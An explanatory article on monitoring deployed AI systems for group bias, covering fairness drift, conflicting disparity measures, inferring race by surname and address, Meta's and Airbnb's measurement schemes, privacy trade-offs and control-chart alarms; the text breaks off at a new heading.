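# Monitoring deployed AI systems for bias: finding newly affected groups, acting on what is found, and deciding when to retrain

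## What is post-deployment bias monitoring?

Post-deployment bias monitoring is the repeated measurement of how an AI system treats different groups of people while the system is in use. It measures disparities, which are differences between groups in how often the system errs or in what it decides. A disparity does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination, because there may be a lawful reason for it. The groups can be as broad as women and men or as narrow as women under 30, and one person can belong to several at once. An affected group is made up of people whose lives the system's outputs change. These people often never use the system themselves. For example, a welfare applicant does not log in to the model that scores the application.

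Responsibility is usually split between the provider, which builds a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that rents a language model from a technology company may have to answer for decisions that rely on software it cannot inspect or prevent from changing.

Before launch, developers test a model for fairness by running it on past data to estimate how it will treat people later. A one-off audit, usually done by an outsider, examines the system at a single point in time. Monitoring keeps producing results after deployment. The boundary is a little blurry in practice. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) counts any type of measurement as monitoring once a system is at least partly in operation, and one participant in the paper's workshops asked what separates monitoring from an audit. A workable answer is that monitoring is meant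 to detect when an audit's findings stop being true.

Many organisations have no means of catching bias that emerges after launch. Narla (2026) reports in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* that they typically audit consequential systems once, at launch, and rarely monitor them afterwards. A thorough audit can also take several months, and Ajarra and Basu (2026) note in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that the owner may change the model in the meantime.

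### Four ways the effects can shift

The people a system is used on can change after deployment. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) describes a sepsis warning model that raised 43% more alerts in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, because the mix of patients and symptoms had shifted so much, and went out of service for a time. The change can also be slower, as when a lender expands into a new region where applicants' records differ from those its model learned from.

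The same facts about an applicant can also come to predict a different outcome. Suppose that ten years with one employer is a good sign of reliable repayment, until the largest factory in a district closes. Applications from the district look the same as before, but a long job history is no longer as good a sign of repayment, and the model's new mistakes fall on people who live in one place and may share an ethnic background. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes, that alters how a model performs. Fairness drift is a change over time in the performance gap between groups.

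Sometimes the model itself changes, and the deployer may not know. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five providers decide whether and how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The experiment ran three times over 13 months and used 248,400 model calls. Four models were audited in September 2025. A year later, providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the access route that the audit used. The fourth was still available under the same name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but the premium it gave them was about four fifths as large as before, and its overall pattern of bias differed significantly from the earlier one.

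Facchini separates two causes, using "drift" more widely than the definition above. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model under the same name but changes how it serves it, for instance by adding new safety filters or changing default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. Notice periods ranged from zero to six months, whereas New York City accepts an audit of a hiring tool for a year. The four-fifths figure may not hold for other tasks or models, because the investment setting is artificial and only one model could be compared with its earlier version. The study is more useful for showing that an audit can stop describing a system even when the deployer has changed nothing. Updates that a deployer orders can also change the gap between groups, so Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, compare each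 updated model with a frozen copy of the original on the same fresh cases.

Finally, a system's use can change while the model, the people it scores and every statistic stay the same. Some US courts use risk scores to direct people on supervision to help that lowers their risk of reoffending. Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a high score can count as a benefit in this setting. If the same score is used in sentencing, a wrong "high risk" label leads to a harsher penalty instead of unneeded help. This harm can grow without any change in error rates, so monitoring only the statistics will miss it, and someone also has to track what the output is used for.

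### Why overall accuracy hides harm

Most organisations already track some overall measure of a model's performance. This is a poor way to detect disparities between groups, because a large group's results can mask a small group's. If 9,000 of 10,000 cases come from group A and 1,000 from group B, for example, group A has 90% of the weight in the model's overall accuracy.

| | Cases | Error rate at launch | Errors at launch | Error rate later | Errors later |
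|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,000 | 10% | 900 | 9% | 810 |
| Group B | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 19% | 190 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 |

At launch, the model errs equally often in both groups. Later, it errs more than twice as often in group B, but the overall error rate is unchanged. Group A is nine times as large, so a drop of one percentage point in its error rate offsets a rise of nine points in group B's. A slight improvement elsewhere can offset a larger rise in a group's error rate the smaller that group is.

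In practice, gaps between groups do change after launch. Davis and colleagues followed surgical risk models through ten years of US veterans' records and saw some gaps widen and others narrow. The simple remedy at this first level is to compute the error rate for each group separately. But an error rate combines two different kinds of mistake, and which one the system made matters a great deal to the person affected.

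### Counting the errors

In this example, a lender uses a model to predict which applicants will default, and refuses everyone the model flags. A confusion table sorts applicants by the model's prediction and by whether they would have defaulted if given a loan. The table below has 1,000 applicants in each group. A real lender couldn't complete it, because it can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The example also assumes that the lender knows which group each applicant belongs to.

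| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default, refused (true positives) | 150 | 300 |
| Would default, approved (false negatives) | 50 | 100 |
| Would repay, refused (false positives) | 100 | 200 |
| Would repay, approved (true negatives) | 700 | 400 |

Several measures of disparity come out of these eight numbers.

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ all who would repay | 100/800 = 12.5% | 200/600 = 33.3% |
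| False positive share | false positives ÷ everyone in the group | 100/1,000 = 10% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| False discovery rate | false positives ÷ all refused | 100/250 = 40% | 200/500 = 40% |
| Approval rate | all approved ÷ everyone in the group | 750/1,000 = 75% | 500/1,000 = 50% |

The adverse impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. Here it is 50% divided by 75%, or 0.67. A US employment guideline treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and researchers also use this threshold in other fields.

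The false positive rate is a reliable applicant's risk of being wrongly refused. The false positive share measures how much wrongful refusals affect a group as a whole. The false discovery rate helps a loan officer judge how far to trust a refusal. This model has the same false discovery rate for both groups, but group B does worse on all the other measures.

The same thing happens with real data. Amsterdam built a model to select welfare applications for investigation, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first version's results by nationality. Among applicants who had done nothing to warrant an investigation, the model flagged 43.88% of the non-Dutch and 25.86% of the Dutch. Wrongly flagged people made up 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% of all Dutch applicants. But among the applicants it flagged, 39.60%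 of the Dutch and 33.33% of the non-Dutch were flagged wrongly, so the model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first two measures and against Dutch applicants on the third.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that the harm lies in being investigated without cause, when officials may ask for bank statements or visit the home, and that groups should bear this burden evenly. That choice is defensible, but it can leave blameless people in different groups with different risks of being wrongly flagged. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that has done nothing wrong. If 80% of one group and 60% of another are blameless, an equal false positive share of 10% means that a blameless person runs a 12.5% risk of a wrongful flag in the first group and a 16.7% risk in the second. The city adjusted the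 model to close the gap, but in a live pilot in 2023 the gap reappeared in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged.

Ratios between groups need particular care because they can be close to parity even when the predicted rates are far from the actual ones. In a test on data from the loan platform Lending Club, Narla found that one model predicted default 2.78 times as often for the lowest income quarter as for the highest. Setting separate cut-offs for each group brought the ratio to 0.97, close to parity. But the corrected model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quarter, whereas the original had predicted it for under 4%, and about 20% actually defaulted.

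### Why the measures conflict

It would be convenient to demand equality on every measure at once. When groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, that is generally impossible, and the lender's table shows why. The model there is right about 60% of its refusals in both groups and catches 75% of the defaulters in both. A reliable applicant in group B nevertheless runs almost three times the risk of refusal. Chouldechova gives the identity that connects these quantities:

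FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

FPR is the false positive rate. The base rate, p, is the share of the group for whom the outcome, here default, occurs. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, so it equals one minus the false discovery rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of actual defaulters whom the model flags.

In a group of n people, pn would default, and the model correctly flags TPR × pn of them. For every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1−p)n people who would have repaid gives the false positive rate, and n cancels. For group A, where p is 20%, the rate is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.75, or 12.5%. For group B, where p is 40%, it is 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.75, or 33.3%.

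If PPV and TPR are equal across the groups, the last two factors are the same for both, so the false positive rates must differ in proportion to p/(1−p). To equalize the false positive rates, the lender has to let PPV or TPR differ between the groups. All three measures can be equal only if the base rates are equal or the model never flags anyone wrongly, in which case 1−PPV is zero and so are both false positive rates.

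This arithmetic explains a public dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those rates and equal PPV and TPR, the identity gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was larger, partly because the score also labelled a higher share of Black reoffenders than white reoffenders as high-risk.

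*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores instead of yes-or-no flags. The first of its three conditions is calibration, meaning that in each group, about 30% of people with a score of 30% turn out positive. The other two are that average scores are equal across groups among people who turn out positive, and also among those who do not. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The result applies to human judges as well as software.

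How much this matters depends on how far apart the base rates are. If group B's default rate were 22% instead of 40%, the same PPV and TPR would give false positive rates of 14.1% and 12.5%, a gap that many organisations would tolerate. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) relies on this point and cites tests on 18 real datasets, in which allowing a small disparity left many models that were roughly fair on several supposedly incompatible measures. This is consistent with the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that the conditions can all nearly hold only where base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

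Adding more measures does not solve the problem either. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) prove that a model can satisfy any finite checklist of fairness criteria and still violate another, as long as the groups' data differ at all. The result is a little less alarming than it sounds, because its criteria include a very wide range of statistical differences, many of which nobody would regard as unjust. Still, it means that passing every check on a list does not prove a model is fair.

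So somebody has to choose a measure, and the sensible basis is the harm at stake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that triggers a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a physician reads against a single threshold. The organisation should choose before launch, because if it picks a measure after seeing the results, it can nearly always find one that makes the system look fair.

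The identity also matters for monitoring because base rates change over time. Suppose a recession raises group A's default rate from 20% to 30%, while the model still catches 75% of defaulters and wrongly refuses 12.5% of reliable applicants. Its false discovery rate in group A falls from 40% to 28%, while group B's stays at 40%. A monitor tracking this measure would report a new disparity, even though the model is as accurate as before for defaulters and for reliable payers in both groups, so anyone reading the alarm also needs to see the base rates.

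Those base rates depend on the accuracy of the records behind them. Amsterdam's published percentages imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were labelled "investigation worthy". The labels came from past investigations, and Lighthouse Reports warns that caseworkers may have been more likely to wrongly label non-Dutch applicants. If so, part of the difference in base rates results from caseworkers treating the two groups unequally.

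### What practitioners say is missing

The fullest recent survey of the field is the one by Rao and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside specialists and a larger one with 157 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. Its main concern is generative AI, though the authors consider the concepts relevant to other kinds as well. They sort monitoring into six categories:

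- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality
- security: whether it withstands attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows the relevant rules
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

Bias is not one of the six categories. A participant's question about how to tell whether some groups suffer a disproportionate share of adverse events appears under large-scale impacts, but a widening gap in error rates between groups could also count as a failure of functionality or compliance. Three teams could therefore each assume that another is monitoring for bias.

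Participants also said they lacked reliable records of the right answers to compare outputs with, and agreed thresholds for when a deviation should prompt a review. They did not know how often to check, or whether events should determine when they did. Facchini's results favour checks triggered by events, since a fixed schedule does not take into account when a provider swaps a model.

The complaint most relevant to bias is about what happens after detection. Participants found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and one asked who could act on a finding. The survey gathers views from notes and does not measure how many organisations lack a plan, so it does not show how common the problem is. The concern still matters because the participants work on monitoring, and because a disparity continues to do harm if nobody has the authority to correct it, even when the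 organisation measures it well.

They were missing a correction loop, the intended path from an observed disparity to diagnosis, decision, remedy and a new check. In a self-reinforcing loop, by contrast, a model's outputs shape its later data and so strengthen its errors. Ferrara (2026) describes this as a vicious cycle in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*.

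## How is bias measured when group membership is unknown?

The calculations so far require an organisation to know which group each person belongs to, and often it doesn't. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, but it also generally bars them from asking applicants' race, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. Mortgage lenders are the exception, because they have to collect and report it. The ban on asking is meant to keep race out of the decision, but it also prevents a credit card company from simply comparing approval rates for Black and white applicants. Other organisations never had a reason to ask. The US tax authority doesn't record taxpayers' race, and few companies need to know a customer's religion or disability.

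An organisation that doesn't know people's group membership can ask them to state it voluntarily, infer it from names and addresses, or pay raters to judge it from names and photographs. It can also encrypt the data or add random noise so that nobody sees an individual's answer, but it still needs one of the first three methods to get the group labels.

### Asking people

Self-report is the usual benchmark for other methods, and often the only practical way to learn about disability or religion. US lenders that are not allowed to require an answer can still ask for a voluntary one. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) notes that they may do so if the answer won't affect the decision and is used only to check compliance.

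Asking people which group they belong to can mislead because some don't answer, and they may differ from those who do. Suppose a lender approves half of 1,000 applicants from group B, then sends every applicant a questionnaire asking their group. If 60% of the approved applicants reply but only 30% of the refused ones do, the lender hears from 300 approved and 150 refused applicants and calculates an approval rate of 67% instead of 50%. Asking before the decision removes this distortion, but it doesn't help with people who decline because they expect the answer to count against them.

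### Inferring race from surname and address

The standard US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. The federal consumer finance regulator used it in a $98 million case against a car lender. It produces a probability for each racial group, by Bayes' rule:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here r is a racial group, s a surname and g an area. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. The census publishes this share for common surnames. P(g | r) is the share of the group's whole population that lives in the area. The denominator adds up the same product for every group, so that the probabilities total one.

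For example, a person has a surname whose holders are 60% group A and 40% group B, and lives in an area that is home to 1% of all A members and 3% of all B members. Multiplying the surname and area figures gives 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for A and 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 for B. Dividing 0.012 by the total of 0.018 gives a probability of two thirds that the person belongs to B, although A was more likely based on the surname alone. Only the ratio between the area figures matters, so 2% and 6% would give the same answer.

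In the second step, the address raises the probability of B because B members are over-represented in the area, even though they are a minority of its residents. In a population of 80,000 A members and 20,000 B members, this area, which is three times as common among B members as among A members, would contain 800 people from A and 600 from B.

The formula assumes that within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. Relatives who share a surname and live near each other violate this assumption, but the predictions are often still usable. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on a million North Carolina voters, who state their race when they register. The group it rated most probable was correct for 79.6% of them.

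### How wrong labels change the measured gap

A method can identify most people's group correctly and still get the gap between groups badly wrong. The error depends on which people are mislabelled and on how the analyst uses the probabilities of group membership. Under thresholding, the analyst assigns each person to the most probable group, or to a group whose probability passes a cut-off. Under weighting, a person with a 70% probability of belonging to A counts as 0.7 of an A member and 0.3 of a B member.

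The example below adapts one by Chen and colleagues. A lender has 200 applicants in two areas and uses area alone to infer group.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Everyone approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer area | 56 of 70 (80%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 74 of 100 |
| Poorer area | 12 of 30 (40%) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 26 of 100 |
| Both areas | 68 of 100 | 32 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

The true gap is 36 percentage points. The lender sees only the right-hand column, and knows from the census that the richer area is 70% A and the poorer one 70% B. Thresholding labels everyone in the richer area A and everyone in the poorer area B, which gives a gap of 74 − 26 = 48 points. Thresholding overstates the gap because it counts the B members with the best chance of approval as A, and the A members with the worst chance as B. Weighting estimates A's approval rate as 0.7 × 74% + 0.3 × 26% = 59.6% and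 B's as 40.4%, a gap of 19.2 points, which is about half the true one.

Weighting understates the gap because it can't separate A members from B members who live in the same area, and in each area A members do 20 points better. It would give the right answer if the lender treated neighbours alike. Weighting is therefore least accurate when people with similar names and addresses fare differently because of their race, which is the bias a monitor most needs to find.

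On real data the direction of the error varies. Chen and colleagues used about 17 million US mortgage applications that recorded applicants' stated race, and again inferred race from area alone. Thresholding overstated the gaps, while weighting understated them. A stricter cut-off made the overstatement worse, and raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the share of applications with no label from 6.5% to 63%. Running both calculations does not guarantee that the real gap lies between the two results. Among the North Carolina voters, the real gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 points, but thresholding put it at 32.5 and weighting at 24.1.

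Xin and colleagues found that inferring race overstated the racial gap in car insurance premiums. They matched North Carolina voters to the average premium for their postal area, age and gender, and inferred race with a version of BISG that also uses first names. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' by stated race and $3.42 higher by inferred race. Mixing people from different groups under one label would alone have reduced the measured gap to $1.71, but the errors were also correlated with local conditions that affect premiums, which increased the gap by more than the mixing reduced it. The dataset makes an overstatement more likely, because it assigns the same premium to everyone of the same age and gender in a postal area.

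In lending, where neighbours can be treated differently, BISG can instead understate a disparity. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) compared approval rates on an online marketplace for small-business loans. The gap between Black and other applicants was 1.3 percentage points when BISG was used to infer race, and 2.3 when software and human reviewers classified the owners' photographs. In a second set of loans, where borrowers had stated their race, BISG's errors about who was Black outnumbered its correct identifications by more than two to one. Black and white Americans share many surnames, largely as a legacy of slavery, so a surname is weak evidence of which of the two groups a person belongs to.

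Their paper also describes how a regulator's use of BISG can distort lenders' incentives. A lender that knows about it can close its measured gap by approving more applicants whose names and addresses BISG associates with being Black, whether or not they are Black. This doesn't help Black applicants with other names and addresses. The loan data are consistent with lenders responding this way, but don't prove that any lender did so on purpose.

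McCartan and colleagues offer a partial fix. They assume that among people of the same race in the same area, surname is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose that in one area, people with one surname have an 80% probability of belonging to B and an approval rate of 44%, while people with another have a 20% probability and a rate of 56%. The only group approval rates that fit both surnames are 60% for A and 40% for B. With equally many people under each surname, weighting would estimate this 20-point gap at about 7 points. On the voter data, the method estimated a gap of 48.5 points against the true 54.6, far closer than either standard calculation. The method fails if the decision-maker reacts to the name itself, so it would be a poor choice for checking a hiring tool that reads CVs.

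Errors in the measured gap depend on where customers live and how outcomes vary between areas, so a lender that expands into a new region may see its measured gap move even though it treats every group as before. A constant error would matter less for monitoring, since a change in the gap would still show up. If the lender can get even a few thousand customers to state their race, it can check how the inferred labels err for them and repeat the check when its customers change.

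### Meta's housing adverts

The best-documented use of inferred race in continuous monitoring is Meta's Variance Reduction System, which the company agreed to build to settle a lawsuit. The US Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that the company's software for choosing who sees housing adverts discriminated by race, sex, religion, disability and other protected characteristics. The two sides settled the same day, and Meta also paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time.

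"Variance" here means the difference in demographic mix between the people eligible to see an advert under the advertiser's settings and the people who actually see it. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience and 38% of the actual one, the variance for sex is 12 percentage points. While an advert is running, the system repeatedly estimates the mix of people who have seen it and compares this with the eligible audience. It then adjusts the advert's bids in the automated auctions for ad space so that under-represented groups see it more often. The system estimates race using BISG, with random noise added for privacy.

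The settlement set targets for the share of adverts that had to stay within a given variance, and the consultancy Guidehouse checked compliance as independent reviewer. Its figures for the first reporting period cover housing adverts shown more than 1,000 times.

| | Maximum variance | Target share of adverts | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| Sex | 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% |
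| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% |

Meta met every target, though more than a fifth of the adverts still had a variance above 10% for estimated race. The Justice Department required higher shares by the end of 2023, with 91.7% of adverts having a variance within 10% for sex and 81.0% for estimated race.

Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, in this report and in another. Because Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied, the match confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show whether BISG had put people in the right groups. Guidehouse also used synthetic data to explore how sensitive the results were to the added noise and the BISG cut-offs.

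Variance can fall without any more people in the underrepresented group seeing an advert, a problem that Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) calls "leveling down". Suppose a housing advert with equal numbers of eligible men and women reaches 600 men and 400 women, giving a variance of 10%. Meta could bring that to zero by showing the advert to 200 fewer men, without reaching any more women. Also tracking how many people in each group saw the advert would reveal this. Variance is measured against the eligible audience, so it also misses cases where an advertiser's own settings exclude a group.

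Meta announced plans in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) to extend the system to employment and credit adverts, but the agreed targets applied only to housing. Court oversight was due to run until June 27, 2026. There appears to be no public account of whether Meta has kept the system, or any outside check on it, since then.

### Airbnb's perceived race

Airbnb, the home rental platform, needed to measure the race a host would perceive, because hosts could turn guests away after seeing a name and a photograph. Its Project Lighthouse, launched in 2020 for US users, therefore has people judge race from first names and profile photographs. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) reports that early internal research found BISG too inaccurate for this purpose. Software that analyzes faces was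 also ruled out, pending more scrutiny from civil rights and privacy groups. Perceived race would be less suitable for testing a loan model that doesn't use applicants' photographs.

Airbnb's Project Lighthouse mainly measures the share of attempted bookings that succeed. Fortune (2022) reported that the 2021 figures came from a random sample of 750,000 requests. The latest results are in Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024).

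| Perceived race | Success rate, 2021 | Success rate, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Gap | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |

The booking success rate for guests perceived as Asian or Latino rose from 93.4% to just under 96%. The gap between Black and white guests was, as Airbnb says, "nearly cut in half", from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4, but Black guests' relative disadvantage shrank only a little. In 2021, 8.6% of attempts by Black guests failed, against 5.9% for white guests, or 1.46 times as often. In 2023 the figures were 5.2% and 3.8%, or 1.37 times as often. Much of the narrowing in percentage points came from bookings becoming easier for everyone.

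The figures also don't isolate discrimination by hosts. The success rate includes instant bookings, which no host has to approve, and Airbnb attributes part of the improvement to letting more guests use them and to reminding hosts about unanswered requests. These changes help guests, but they don't show whether hosts who look at a request have become fairer. The results are also ageing. In September 2026, the project's web page, Airbnb's *2024 update* (2024), still presented the report with the 2023 figures as the latest.

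### The privacy objection

A company that wants to find out whether it treats Black customers worse has to create records of which customers are Black, or which ones it thinks are. Somebody could steal those records, or staff could use them to target the people they describe. Basu and colleagues consider this a serious concern because of the history of racial profiling in the US and public distrust of technology companies with personal data. They add that a wrong label can also harm a person. Another objection to inferring race is that it assigns people a race without asking them, including people who would have refused to say.

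The main argument for collecting data on group membership is that going without it leaves any discrimination in place and makes it harder to prove. Organisations often have a legal duty to treat groups fairly whether or not they hold the data to check, and the EU allows some use of sensitive data to detect bias under strict conditions. Measuring a gap between groups also requires only group totals, so no one needs to be able to look up an individual.

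Airbnb's system first blurs each guest's record of accepted and rejected requests until at least k guests share the same values (k-anonymity). An outside partner under a confidentiality agreement receives the guests' names and photographs in a file that Airbnb can't decrypt, and returns each guest's perceived race, identified by a random number. Airbnb discards the link to user accounts, then joins the race labels to the blurred records. If everyone in a blurred group had the same label, an intruder who knew that a guest was in the group would learn the guest's race, so the system changes some labels at random. The system deletes the data after 30 days. It aims to prevent targeting on a large scale, since an intruder could still guess race by looking at a few profile photographs.

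Protecting privacy makes measurements of bias less precise. In Airbnb's simulations, making each guest indistinguishable within a group of 5 or 10 raised the smallest detectable effect of a product change by up to 20%, which a larger sample could offset. The loss of precision is greater for small subgroups, because each extra detail in a record, such as age, makes it harder to find enough matching guests. A check on older Black women therefore requires obscuring the data much more than a check on Black guests as a whole.

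Other techniques keep even the organisation from seeing individual answers. With noised data, each person might toss a coin and answer truthfully on heads. On tails, they toss again and let the second coin decide between yes and no. If 20% of approved applicants belong to group B, about 35% will say yes: half of the 20%, plus a quarter of everyone. The lender can work backwards from 35% to 20%, but a single yes doesn't prove that the person belongs to group B. With encrypted computation, an applicant's device can record the answer as 1 for yes or 0 for no, then split it into two random-looking numbers that add up to it. The lender gets one number and an independent partner gets the other. Each adds up its numbers for the approved applicants, and the two totals must be combined to find how many belong to group B.

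These methods protect against leaks better than against misuse by the organisation itself. Users have to trust that Airbnb runs the system it describes, and Airbnb's own security staff review the partner. But Airbnb consulted civil rights and privacy groups and published the design, so outsiders can at least criticise it. Asking people for their group membership is the most respectful option where they can decline without penalty, even if the data are less complete.

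### Who the methods miss

BISG can only identify groups that appear in its tables. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the US census often undercounts racial minorities, and that its surname files leave out many minority surnames because too few people have them. The categories are also broad. People of Chinese, Indian, Filipino and Vietnamese descent all count as Asian, so a lender could treat one of these groups badly while its figures for Asian applicants looked normal.

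The method is least accurate for people outside the large categories. In the North Carolina data that Xin and colleagues used, it correctly placed only 7,327 (13%) of the 54,639 voters in the residual group "Others". It also labelled nearly a third of Black voters as white. Greenwald and colleagues found that the Black borrowers BISG fails to identify as Black tend to be better educated and to live in better-off areas. If a lender refuses a loan to a Black doctor in a mostly white suburb, the refusal will probably be counted as a white applicant's.

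The two large schemes, Meta's and Airbnb's, don't measure bias by disability or religion. The lawsuit against Meta covered both, but the targets that followed were only for sex and estimated race. Airbnb's raters judge only race, and most disabilities wouldn't be visible in a photograph. To find bias against these groups, an organisation has to ask people directly about their disability or religion, or rely on complaints.

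## How can a monitor tell a real change from chance?

Once an organisation has group labels, it can recalculate its disparities every week, but the results will vary even if the model treats everyone as before. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 10% of reliable applicants in both group A and group B, and 200 reliable applicants from each group apply every week. The weekly gap between the two groups' rates then has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so chance alone will produce a gap of roughly 6 points or more in about one week in 20. A monitor has to avoid raising an alarm in those weeks and still detect when the gap really widens.

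### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

The usual tool is a significance test. At the 5% level, a test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when there is no real disparity. That is tolerable for a single audit, but a monitor tests repeatedly. With 52 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%, and the average number is 2.6. Ten such tests a week would produce an average of 26 false alarms a year, and searching complaint data for unlisted groups can involve far more tests. After investigating that many false alarms, staff are unlikely to take the next alarm seriously.

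Some monitors instead retest all the data collected so far. Successive tests then share data, so the chance of a false alarm within a year is lower than 93%, but it is still well above 5% and keeps rising as long as the checks continue. The simplest fix is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so that each weekly test has about a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The lender above would then raise an alarm only when the weekly gap reached about 10 points, instead of 6. It would also have to fix the number of checks in advance, which is awkward for a system with no planned end date.

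### Control charts

Factories had the same problem long before software did. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations over time instead of judging each measurement separately. For a gap between groups it can take this form:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + S_t − μ₀ − κ)

S_t is the gap in period t, and μ₀ is the average gap during a baseline period when the model was working normally. The allowance κ allows for deviations too small to matter. The running total C starts at zero, can't go negative, and triggers an alarm when it reaches the limit h. In the example below, the baseline gap is 4 points, the allowance is 1 point and the limit is 5 points. That limit is unrealistically low, to keep the example short.

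| Week | Gap | Gap minus baseline and allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 6 (alarm) |

No single week looks alarming here, and a chart that checked each week separately against a limit of 10 points would not have raised an alarm. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) shows the same advantage of a running total on escalator maintenance records. By the 16th observation, the running total was high enough for an alarm even under a limit that allows an average of one false alarm per 3,000 observations. The chart that checked each observation separately did not detect the change, even with a limit loose enough to allow one false alarm in every 50 observations.

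Choosing a limit involves a trade-off, which Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) measured on simulated clinical risk models in *KAISEN*. They tracked the gap in error rates between patients with public or no insurance and those with commercial insurance, in successive windows of 1,200 patients. Partway through each of 48 runs, they made the model miss more of the sick patients in the first group. The limits are multiples of the gap's standard deviation in the baseline period.

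| Limit | Changes detected (of 48) | Mean delay when detected | False alarms | Average windows between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 | about 1,800 patients | 59 | 10 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 | about 3,000 patients | 27 | 21 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 | about 3,400 patients | 11 | 52 |

The stricter limits remove most false alarms and lose only three detections, but the delay column leaves out the runs in which no alarm came. The errors were also spread very unevenly across the three random seeds used to simulate each disease. At the middle limit, all 27 false alarms came from one seed and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The seed with most of the missed changes had the noisiest baseline, so the rule set the highest limit in the runs where the change was hardest to see. An organisation that tunes its limit at one hospital therefore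 can't assume it will work at another. The data are synthetic, so the detection rates themselves are weak evidence about real hospitals.

A refinement called risk adjustment stops changes in the mix of people from causing alarms. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, applied it to two commercial products that read chest X-rays in British hospitals. For each possible finding, they estimated from the patient's age and sex how likely the software was to report it. The chart then kept a running total of the evidence that the odds of a report had doubled. If the expected probability is 10%, a positive output adds 0.60 to the total and a negative one subtracts 0.10. They simulated 5,000 runs without any change to find a limit for the total with about a 5% chance of a false alarm.

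Most of the outputs stayed stable. The study replayed old scans, and several of its authors work for the company that makes the monitoring platform. It reports these results for only one of its two sites, because the other site's data had passed the platform's 30-day retention limit before anyone extracted them. A hospital would need a separate chart for each group to look for disparities.

### Testing by betting

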